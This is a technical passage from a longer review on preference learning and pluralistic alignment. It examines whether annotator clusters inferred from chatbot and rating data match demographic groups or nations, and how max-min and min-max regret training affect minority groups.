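A developer may care less about whether the two groupings match than about which one better predicts new judgments. Suppose people in cluster 1 pick the longer answer 80% of the time and people in cluster 2 pick it 20% of the time. If 60% of demographic group A and 40% of group B are in cluster 1, and the rest are in cluster 2, group A picks the longer answer 56% of the time and group B 44%. Predictions based on the cluster are then right 80% of the time, compared with 56% for predictions based on the demographic group. This comparison is fair only if it uses judgments that were not used to form the clusters.

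### Clusters formed from judgments

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on several public datasets in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had a language model read some of an annotator's ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A second language model learned to predict ratings from these descriptions.

To form clusters, they took 100 of the descriptions and measured how well each predicted each annotator's ratings. They then searched for the two, four or eight descriptions that predicted best when every annotator was assigned to one of them. This is hard assignment, with a written description in place of each group's reward model. They used some of each new annotator's ratings to choose a cluster and predicted the rest.

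The table shows how much each kind of information about a person improved predictions, as an average per rating in nats (one nat equals 1.44 bits). OpinionQA contains survey answers from about 10,000 Americans. Kumar and colleagues' 2021 dataset contains toxicity ratings of social media comments. In DICES, 160 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were harmful.

| Information about the annotator | OpinionQA | Toxic comments | DICES |
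|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Race | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Education | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| Age | not used | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Politics | 0.091 | 0.001 | not used |
| All recorded traits | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Two clusters | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.064 |
| Four clusters | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Eight clusters | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.098 |

On DICES, four clusters raised accuracy from 72% to 76%, while the recorded traits didn't improve it. A single earlier rating by the same person provided 0.025 nats of information, more than ten times as much as all five traits together. Results were similar on the toxic comments, although two clusters didn't help there and four were needed. The most informative trait on that dataset was how important religion was to the annotator, at 0.010 nats.

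OpinionQA is the exception. Political ideology alone was about as informative as two clusters, and all the recorded traits together were slightly more informative than eight clusters, though gender, race and education predicted almost nothing. One cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, even though the method didn't use ideology labels. This is not very surprising, because the survey asked for political opinions and ideology summarizes such opinions.

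The four DICES clusters, by contrast, each contained a similar mix of people from every demographic group. Sorensen and colleagues show this overlap in charts but do not test it against chance. With 160 annotators, the clusters average 40 members each, so a demographic group's share near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Moderate demographic differences between the clusters could therefore go unnoticed.

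The cluster descriptions in the two-cluster solution for DICES suggest that the two sets of annotators differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerated. Like the clusters of annotators who judged sexist tweets, these clusters could be divisions of a continuous range of tolerance.

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, used a different approach and reported clusters that do reflect demographics. In one of their datasets, 784 people judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. They trained a model to predict each judgment from the sentence and the annotator's identifier, then clustered the model's internal representations. Each clustered point represented one person's judgment of one sentence, so an annotator could appear in several clusters.

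*Discovering Latent Annotator Groups Without Demographic Labels in Preference Learning* compares its clusters with annotators' politics and education using two measures. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common category. The other measure is the percentage of clusters that are "prototypical", meaning that their makeup differs from the whole dataset's by more than 10%. With the paper's preferred model, 7 of 19 clusters were prototypical for politics and 4 of 19 for education. One cluster was 64% left-leaning, compared with 44% of all annotators, and another was 51% right-leaning, compared with 27%.

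This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average political purity was 0.51, but 44% of annotators were left-leaning, so even random clusters would have a purity of about 0.44 or more. Purity was highest, at 0.71, for a set of barely separated clusters. The 10% threshold doesn't account for chance either. If the threshold means percentage points, and each cluster contained 41 people drawn at random (784 divided by 19), the left-leaning share would differ from 44% by more than that about a fifth of the time. A better test would shuffle the political labels between annotators, keeping each person's judgments together, and count how many clusters still looked prototypical.

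In a second dataset, 398 people reacted to statements about global warming, a political subject like those in OpinionQA. One cluster was 66% Republican, although Republicans were only 21% of the annotators. Vitsakis and colleagues selected their examples from the prototypical clusters, so the examples show the strongest matches rather than typical ones.

### What demographics add when the annotator is known

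Comparing clusters with demographic groups doesn't show whether demographics explain something about a person that their past judgments don't. Researchers can test this by giving a model the annotators' identifiers, then seeing whether adding demographic information helps.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict annotators' judgments. It used 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, who had made about 22 judgments each. The basic model had one shared language model and a separate final layer for every annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, so all women's judgments, for example, passed through the same layer. A third kept these extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, with the same group sizes. If demographics matter, the second version should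 predict judgments better than the third.

It didn't. The table shows the results for gender as macro-averaged F1, a score out of 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

No comparison between real and random groups was statistically significant, whether the groups were based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

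Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, extended the question to five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict 2,614 Americans' ratings from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text plus an annotator identifier, or all of these together.

When models were tested on new texts but with annotators seen in training, demographics improved predictions, though annotator identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to identifiers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, demographics barely helped on any dataset.

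The model had apparently been using demographic profiles to identify individual annotators. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. A model that receives the second profile can learn that one person's habits. To check this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique profiles to annotators with common ones. The improvement came mainly from those with unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the rest. They note another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more.

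The worked example shows why demographics add so little once a model has annotator identifiers. Learning that someone belongs to demographic group A multiplies the odds that they are in cluster 1 by 1.5 (60/40), while seeing them pick one longer answer multiplies those odds by 4 (80/20). After 20 judgments, the demographic label hardly matters. It should be most useful for people who haven't judged anything yet, which makes the poor results on new annotators stronger evidence that it adds little.

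The results again differ for political surveys. In the OpinionQA data, adding all the recorded traits to Sorensen and colleagues' written descriptions raised the information from 0.117 to 0.158 nats, as much as 32 of the person's earlier answers provided on their own. Adding the traits did not improve the results on toxic comments or DICES.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, are more optimistic about demographics. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. It uses the text and the annotator's identity and demographics to choose two or three experts to predict each rating. They compared it with several alternatives, including one that used only the text and the annotator's identity.

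On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did best for most groups on offensive comments and on a new dataset in which 589 people rated how doctors spoke to patients. On DICES, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly, it did worse than a version of Llama.

The demographics may not have caused these gains, because the models also differed in structure. Jury Learning, an earlier model that also uses both identity and demographics, did much worse than DEM-MoE on the toxicity data. Comparing DEM-MoE with a version that has shuffled demographic labels would test the effect of demographics more directly.

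Two features of the data may also have favored demographics. Only 40% of annotators overlapped between the training and test sets in the toxicity data, compared with 85% or more in the other datasets, which made identifiers less useful. The "demographic" information in the doctor dataset included how much people trusted doctors, an attitude closely related to what they were rating.

### Where demographic groups do differ

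Demographic groups can still differ in their average judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that white annotators are, on average, more likely to label African-American English as toxic, and that LGBTQ annotators tend to find homophobic content more toxic than others do. But they also cite a study of four language tasks that found no significant differences between genders.

Xu and colleagues looked for rating differences between demographic groups by regressing ratings on demographic traits. The largest coefficient was for age in the toxicity and offensiveness data and for race in the politeness data. DICES had the weakest demographic signal of their five datasets, and race was its strongest trait. The largest coefficient measures how far the most unusual category is from the rest. That category may have few members, so the coefficient doesn't measure how much of the disagreement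 demographics explain.

Another way to detect a group perspective is to check whether two people from the same group agree more often than two people from different groups. GRASP, a framework that Prabhakaran and colleagues published in 2024, uses such comparisons to analyze disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people can agree more within a group than across the whole population, even though group members still disagree with one another. In the worked example, two people from the same demographic group make the same choice 50.7% of the time, and two people from different groups 49.3% of the time. A large study could show that this gap is real, but such a small gap would not mean that either group has a shared view.

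The most relevant evidence on chatbots comes from HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow ran at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK sent each message to two anonymous chatbots at once and then said which was better. The study's statistical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, gives each of 28 language models an overall score and then adjusts that score for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

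Language model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older group. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

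These rankings describe averages, and small differences can move a model several places. If neighboring models' win rates are half a percentage point apart, a 1.5-point change is enough to move one of them three places. Petrova and colleagues found that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement is probably noise. The rest shows only that age groups would rank the chatbots differently, not that age reliably predicts which chatbot a particular person will choose.

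An annotator's relationship to the subject of a text may matter more than the annotator's demographics alone. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) model the annotator's race together with the race of the people a post is about. They evaluate predictions of how members of the targeted group would judge a post, because they considered those people's experience the most relevant.

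Gupta and colleagues' method had a macro-averaged F1 of 65 out of 100 on a dataset of hate speech. A method that used only the targeted group scored 49, and one that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text scored 55. Both this last method and the new one used the annotator's race, so some of the improvement must come from the structure of the new model. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their method with a model that used annotator identifiers, so the results don't show whether race would still help if the individual were known.

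They also trained a version of their model on a single combined label from each racial group, which removes disagreement within groups. It scored 64, only one point lower than the version that kept everyone's labels. Both versions narrowed the gap between racial groups in how often hateful posts were correctly identified, to 17 percentage points, compared with 23 and 29 for the two alternatives.

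### Different averages, similar people

A difference between group averages can be real, and even important, without being much use for predicting what any individual will do. Inferring individual behavior from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950.

Suppose that people's preference for cautious answers follows a normal distribution in two age groups, and that the older group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference would be nearly seven times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But if we picked one person from each group at random, the older one would prefer more caution only 58% of the time. Age would account for about 2% of the variation between people, and the rest would be within the age groups.

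HUMAINE and the prediction studies don't contradict each other. Averaging over many people cancels out individual variation, which makes the difference between groups clear in a large study, but that variation still affects any prediction about one person. A company can use averages to learn whether older users are less satisfied with its chatbot, but if it wants to know what a particular 60-year-old would prefer, a few of that person's own choices are likely to be much more informative.

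For the same reason, clusters can mix demographic groups that differ on average. If each age group includes people at every level of caution, a method that sorts people by caution will put younger and older people together in every cluster, in proportions that differ slightly between clusters.

### How a study can miss a real match

Small samples are the most obvious problem. If 60:40 splits like those in the worked example existed in the whole population, a study of 100 annotators would find a significant association only about half the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 200 annotators, or about 1,000 if one demographic group made up only 5% of the sample.

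The study of sexist tweets found no significant association with any trait, but it had only 348 annotators of English tweets, so weak associations remain possible. In the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, only 23 of the 5,002 annotators were non-binary. The scores for this group varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points, so the experiment could not have detected a real improvement of 3 points.

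Combinations of traits can predict preferences even when no single trait does. Suppose that young women and older men pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while young men and older women pick it 30% of the time. If all four groups are the same size, women and men both average 50%, and so do younger and older people. Neither gender nor age alone would help predict people's choices, but the two together would predict them with 70% accuracy. The group layers in the 2023 experiment used one trait at a time, so they couldn't represent such a pattern. HUMAINE's model couldn't either, because it adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

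Testing every combination requires far more people. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnicities, three education levels and three political positions make 216 combinations, so a dataset of 1,500 annotators would have about seven people in each. Real datasets can be much sparser. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, the 262 annotators of offensive comments had 177 different profiles, an average of 1.5 people per profile. With so few people, researchers can't tell a shared perspective from one person's habits. For the same reason, the 2025 study of unique profiles could test common combinations of traits on new people but not rare ones.

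Averaging over content can hide differences too. If two ethnic groups disagree by 20 percentage points on posts about one of them and don't differ on other posts, but such posts make up only 5% of a dataset, the average difference is 1 point. Chatbot datasets with few prompts about race, religion or gender may show little demographic disagreement for the same reason. A researcher who expects a difference on particular content should test that content separately.

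Finally, errors in the inferred groups make any match look weaker. The two equally common types from earlier examples pick the longer answer 80% and 30% of the time. If they corresponded exactly to two demographic groups, errors in assigning people to clusters from five comparisons each would lower the mutual information between cluster and demographic group from 1 bit to about 0.5, and the adjusted Rand index from 1 to about 0.6.

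Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by splitting each annotator's judgments in half, clustering the annotators separately on each half, and comparing the results. If the two sets of clusters barely agree, a poor match with demographics is better explained by unreliable clustering than by people's judgments being unrelated to their demographics.

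## Do inferred groups match nations?

Surveys suggest that most disagreement about values is between people in the same country, so training one chatbot per country might still not suit many users. Preferences on everyday chatbot prompts were distributed similarly in five very different countries. No study seems to have directly tested whether latent groups inferred from real preference comparisons match nationality.

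### Clustering people and clustering countries

Researchers can look for national groups in two ways. They can cluster individuals by their choices and then check which countries each cluster's members come from, or they can average the choices within each country and then cluster the countries.

Suppose some people prefer traditional advice and others prefer modern advice. Those who prefer traditional advice make up 70% of country A, 65% of B, 35% of C and 30% of D. Clustering individuals by their preferences finds these two types, each with members in all four countries. Clustering the country averages instead groups A with B and C with D, which looks like a division into two cultures. If the countries are the same size, guessing people's type from their country would be wrong about a third of the time.

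The country averages can't reveal these types, just as the overall rate in anonymous comparisons can't distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. The method also assigns each country to a single cluster, so it can't show divisions within a country.

### Country averages in the Moral Machine experiment

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people choose whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine preferences the experiment measures, such as sparing the young over the elderly, more people over fewer, and pedestrians over passengers. A country's score for each preference is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the two kinds of character.

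Awad and colleagues grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) explains that countries are in the same cluster if their scores are close across all the preferences. These scores are national averages. If a country's respondents spare the young 70% of the time and the elderly 30% of the time overall, its score is 0.40. The score is the same whether each respondent spares the young 70% of the time or 70% of respondents always spare the young and the other 30% always spare the elderly.

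The scores on the project's website can also make countries look further apart than they are, because the website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest, out of 117, gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores to compare four countries. On sparing more people over fewer, the US scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's preference was the weakest of the 117, but its respondents may still have preferred to spare more people.

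The same experiment also provides evidence of variation within countries. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) fits a model in which each respondent has personal weights on a set of moral principles, drawn from a normal distribution around the average for their country or culture. Among Danish respondents, the inferred principles varied from person to person. Because the model assumes a single normal distribution within each country, it can describe this disagreement but isn't designed to find separate moral types.

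### How much variation lies between countries

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, used the World Values Survey to calculate how much of the variance in answers lies between groups. Ethnicity predicted answers to 43% of the questions at a statistically significant level, but only 1% to 2% of the variance was between ethnic groups within a country. The share between countries was about five times as large, or roughly 5% to 10%, which leaves roughly 90% to 95% between people in the same country.

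Another analysis of values supports the same conclusion. In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared three international datasets, including the World Values Survey, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

The share of variation in answers that lies between countries depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) analyzed 243 variables from the survey and found that country mattered more for religion, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups than for economic values and views of science. If national groups exist in chatbot preferences, prompts about religion or sexuality are a good place to look for them.

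*Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that two dimensions explain 71% of the cross-cultural variation among societies. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The 71% is a share of the differences between societies, not of the differences among people within them. If differences between societies made up 10% of the total variance between people, country-level differences on the two dimensions would account for only about 7% of that total.

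Random error in people's answers also lowers these shares, because it adds to the variation within countries but barely changes national averages. If half the variance on a question were random error, a between-country share of 10% would be 20% of the lasting differences between people.

Answers can form national clusters even when only a small share of the variance on each question lies between countries. If two countries are equally large, 10% of the variance on a question lies between them, and answers are normally distributed within each country, the best guess of someone's country from one answer would be right 63% of the time. With 20 such questions whose answers are independent within each country, the best guess would be right 93% of the time. Real answers are not independent, because religious people in any country tend to give similar answers to many questions. A clustering method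 may therefore separate religious from secular people before it separates nations.

Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016), in *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, grouped people by their values before comparing countries. They applied latent class analysis, the forerunner of mixture models in preference learning, to a survey of values in 29 European countries. The five resulting classes were related to nationality but did not match nations. Every country contained a mixture of classes, and most had some probability of membership in all five. However, people in Nordic and Western European countries were more likely to belong to the class that most strongly favored openness over conservation and concern for others over self-interest.

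### Four simulated countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO, their expectation-maximization algorithm, on simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). They used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national polling results on politics, religion, economics and related topics. The training data had 1,500 annotators with 32 questions each, or 48,000 comparisons.

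Chidambaram and colleagues simulated each choice by drawing the preferred answer according to its share in the annotator's country, then picking the rejected answer at random from the others. For example, when asked about using the army against drug traffickers, a simulated Mexican annotator chose "support" 84% of the time, "oppose" 13%, and a refusal or "don't know" 3%.

The table shows how often each method predicted the simulated choices correctly, with the reward margin (the chosen answer's average lead) in brackets.

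| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per country, with countries known | 70.3% (0.73) | 74.0% (1.30) | 73.8% (1.23) | 77.9% (1.18) |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% (0.85) | 71.5% (1.47) | 74.7% (1.56) | 76.7% (1.62) |
| K-means clusters, one model each | 70.2% (0.75) | 71.8% (1.23) | 74.7% (1.31) | 76.5% (1.16) |
| One pooled model | 68.1% (0.61) | 73.2% (1.14) | 75.4% (1.19) | 75.4% (1.19) |

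Knowing the countries hardly improved accuracy. Averaged over the four countries, the country-specific models were right 74.0% of the time, EM-DPO 73.5% and the pooled model 73.0%. As in the experiment with personality phrases, each figure probably has a standard error of about 3 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The way the simulation chose rejected answers helps explain why the pooled model did so well. On the Mexican question, about half the comparisons pair a real answer with "don't know" or a refusal. Always picking the real answer is right in 94% of those comparisons, and it would be right equally often in a country where 84% opposed using the army and 13% supported it. Many comparisons therefore look alike even in countries with opposite opinions.

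EM-DPO had larger reward margins than the models trained on true country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have uncovered latent structure within those labels, but the simulation probably contained none. Real Mexicans who support using the army might also tend to support longer prison sentences, but the simulation used only national percentages, which don't show whether the same people hold both opinions. The paper's description implies that each answer was drawn independently, though it doesn't state this. If so, two simulated Mexicans would differ only by chance and in which questions they received, and there would be no consistent subgroups within Mexico to find.

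The larger margins have simpler possible explanations. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles its margin without changing which answers it predicts. EM-DPO also trains over five rounds, which could increase the margins by itself.

The experiment doesn't show whether the inferred groups matched the countries either. Each country's score comes from whichever EM-DPO model had the highest margin there, so the same model could be best for two countries or even all four. A direct check would compare each annotator's most probable group with their country, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index. The algorithm outputs the responsibilities needed for this comparison, but Chidambaram and colleagues don't report it.

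### Preferences for chatbot responses in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence from real people. The researchers surveyed 15,000 adults through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each.

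One of the four responses was a language model's default. The other three differed on one dimension of values, with one response at each end and a balanced one in the middle. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of Inglehart's two dimensions. A participant's score on each of those two was the average of their choices, counting a traditional or survival response as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1.

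The distributions of scores were very similar in all five countries, each with a single peak near the balanced position and a wide spread. Two dimensions that separate nations in the World Values Survey therefore didn't separate them here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. One prompt asked for productivity tips, for example, whereas the original dimensions came from questions about God, abortion and national pride.

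Chance probably accounts for some of the spread within countries. If the two dimensions were equally common, a participant made only about seven choices on each, and fewer if they sometimes picked the default response. If people chose at random among the three other responses, a quarter of them would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 after seven choices. The similarity of the national averages is more certain, because averaging over 3,000 people removes nearly all of this noise.

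Zhang and colleagues compared score distributions instead of fitting latent groups. A single peak doesn't suggest separate types on these two dimensions, but types could differ in other ways, such as how much detail they prefer.

The same project produced Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. (*MixDPO* lists 3,196 annotators.) The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people choose between the same responses.

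The responses in Community Alignment also cover a wider range of values than usual. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. They then asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the technique Community Alignment uses, and the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Without it, two nations could look alike because annotators rarely had a traditional response to choose.

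### The missing test

None of these studies fits latent groups to choices that real people from several countries made between chatbot responses, and then measures how much the groups overlap with nationality. The Moral Machine clusters are groups of countries, the European classes come from a questionnaire, and EM-DPO's four countries are simulated.

Some study designs make it impossible to test whether inferred groups match nations. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* clusters its English and Spanish annotators separately and standardizes their features within each language. No cluster can then contain people from both languages, so the results can't show whether an English annotator who rarely calls tweets sexist resembles a Spanish one who does the same. PRISM's problem is sample size, with an average of only 20 participants per country.

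Community Alignment is better suited to the test. A researcher could fit a mixture model without country labels and then compare its groups with the five countries, using the same checks as for demographic groups. But the groups may be hard to find. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal reward functions to 200 of these annotators, the personal part added almost nothing to accuracy.

### Language, translation and recruitment

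If such a test did find national clusters, the cause might be language rather than nationality. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone who read French was in France, and everyone who read Portuguese was in Brazil. A method such as variational preference learning, which computes user vectors from the text of responses, could group the participants in France simply because the responses they read were in French.

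The Indian data allow a partial check because half the Indian participants read the prompts in Hindi and half in English. A researcher could compare Hindi and English readers within India, and English readers in India with those in the US. But participants chose their language, and Indians who prefer English may differ from Hindi readers in education or income. Assigning bilingual participants to a language at random would avoid this problem.

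Language models may also write different responses in different languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English, but some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Suppose that Hindi and English readers both pick a traditional response 25% of the time when one is available. If 60% of Hindi response sets and 15% of English ones contain a traditional response, Hindi readers will pick one in 15% of their choices and English readers in about 4%. Clustering people by the responses they chose could then separate the two groups, even though their preferences are the same.

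Translating the same responses into every language prevents this. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators for their survey and left untranslated a few prompts that didn't suit other cultures, such as one about the SAT, an American college admissions test. But translation can introduce differences too. A French translator has to choose between the formal and informal words for "you", while English uses one word for both. If a response sounds too formal in French, French annotators may reject it for its tone, and a researcher reading the English version may attribute their choice to values.

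Recruitment can also create national differences. Suppose that in both India and Italy, 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates prefer technical answers. If graduates make up 90% of the Indian annotators and 40% of the Italian ones, 57% of the Indian annotators and 42% of the Italian ones will prefer technical answers, a 15-point gap due entirely to education.

YouGov's samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Community Alignment hired its annotators through a data-labeling platform, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets, with 2,215 people in total, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education. A researcher who found national clusters in this dataset would therefore need to check whether the clusters remained among annotators with similar education.

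## What changes if training uses inferred groups, recorded groups or no groups?

A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone has to choose whether and how to group people, and how to combine their preferences. These choices can change the chatbot's behavior even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose that three nations have 100 annotators each, and a mixture model sorts all 300 people into two clusters. Cluster P has 51 members from the first nation, 51 from the second and 10 from the third. Everyone else is in cluster Q. The chatbot can answer a prompt with response X, Y or Z, which the clusters value as follows:

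| Cluster | Members | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 112 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Q | 188 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Three reasonable rules pick three different responses:

- The highest average value over all 300 people belongs to Y, with 0.63, ahead of Z (0.60) and X (0.37).
- If each nation casts one vote for its most common first choice, X wins, because narrow majorities in the first two nations prefer it.
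- The best response for the worse-off cluster is Z, which both clusters value at 0.6. X and Y each leave one cluster with 0.

A pooled model, which uses no groups, would also pick Y, because Y wins most comparisons with both X and Z.

X wins the national vote even though 63% of the annotators like it least, and the result would switch to Y if just two people in the first nation moved from P to Q. Grouping by nation isn't enough to make X win. If the developer averaged the values within each nation and then across nations, Y would win again, because the nations are the same size. X wins only because a nation's vote doesn't reflect the size of its majority or how much people value their second choice.

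### Two ways to protect the worst-off group

Looking after the worse-off cluster is an example of max-min training. Let Fₖ(π) be the average reward that group k's reward function gives to the responses of a language model π. Max-min training looks for the model with the highest value of

minₖ Fₖ(π)

Min-max regret compares each group's result with the best it could have had. If πₖ is a model trained for group k alone, the group's regret is

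Rₖ(π) = Fₖ(πₖ) − Fₖ(π)

and training looks for the model with the lowest value of maxₖ Rₖ(π). Both methods keep a penalty for drifting from the original model.

In the example, both rules pick Z, but they can differ when one group gives every response a low value. Suppose one group values response A at 1 and B at 0.3, while another values A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. Max-min picks B because it raises the lowest value from 0.1 to 0.2. Min-max regret picks A because B gives the first group 0.7 less than its preferred response, while A gives the second group only 0.1 less.

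Chakraborty and colleagues proposed max-min training for language models in 2024. Once their sorting algorithm has produced a reward model for each group, training repeatedly calculates each group's average reward for the current model's responses, then updates the model to increase the reward for the group with the lowest average.

The first test had GPT-2 write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred concise ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced positive, concise ones. A review can easily be both, so satisfying the minority required little compromise from the majority.

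The second test reused the opposing pairs of simulated annotators from the sorting test. On reading level, a pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% when the groups were the same size to 49% at a ratio of 2:1 and 42% at 10:1. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, first by the majority's standards and then by the minority's.

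| Training | Reading level | Detail | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority's average win rate was 57% with max-min training and 45% with pooled training on a 10:1 mix of majority and minority data, while the majority did about equally well with both. But each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The max-min reward models appear to have learned from an even mix of the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, where the minority averaged 53%. The experiment doesn't show whether the method could find and protect a group that makes up one user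 in eleven.

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to combine the language models that EM-DPO trains for its groups. Their algorithm first gives the groups equal weights and trains a single model with DPO. Each annotator's comparisons count according to the weights of the groups that person probably belongs to. The algorithm then calculates every group's regret, raises the weights of groups with high regret, and trains again. The table shows the regret of the worst-off group, in units of the models' implicit reward.

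| Method | National opinion polls | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the group models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with plain DPO, the worst regret fell by 46% on the polls and 17% on the personality phrases. On the phrases, another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74, as can happen when training concentrates on the worst case.

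These regrets are for the four groups that EM-DPO inferred and are measured with those groups' own models. The inferred groups may not match the simulated countries or personality types. The results show that the algorithm lowers the regret it is designed to lower, but not that it made any real group better off.

### Why rewards are hard to compare between groups

Max-min training assumes that a reward of 0.6 means the same thing for group P as for group Q. Annotators' choices can't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts them only from differences between scores. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores therefore changes none of the model's predictions.

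If we add 1 to all of Q's values, they become 1 for X, 1.6 for Z and 2 for Y. Q's members would make the same choices, but max-min would now pick X. If we subtract 1 instead, max-min picks Y. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary constant, and separately trained reward models can easily end up with different constants, which may even vary from prompt to prompt.

Constants don't affect min-max regret, because they cancel when two of a group's rewards are subtracted. They don't affect the ranking by average value either, because they shift every response's average equally. A developer who wants to use max-min can fix the constants by convention, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to the original model's responses. Aouad and colleagues' model includes an "outside option" that every user values at zero. Such a convention makes the calculation well defined but assumes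 that all groups are equally well off at the chosen starting point.

The scale of the rewards also affects regret and averages, and it may not reflect how much people care. With a difference of 1 between X and Y, the Bradley–Terry model implies that P's members pick X over Y 73% of the time. If they picked X 95% of the time, the fitted difference would be about 3, even if they cared no more about the result and were only more consistent or more alike. If we triple P's values, X has both the highest average over people and the smallest maximum regret.

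Rescaling every group's rewards to a 0-to-1 range removes the effect of noise, but it assumes the stakes are equally high for everyone. In the college-admissions example, a student who needs a Pell Grant would then count no more than one who is mildly annoyed to read about it.

### What a single model should optimize

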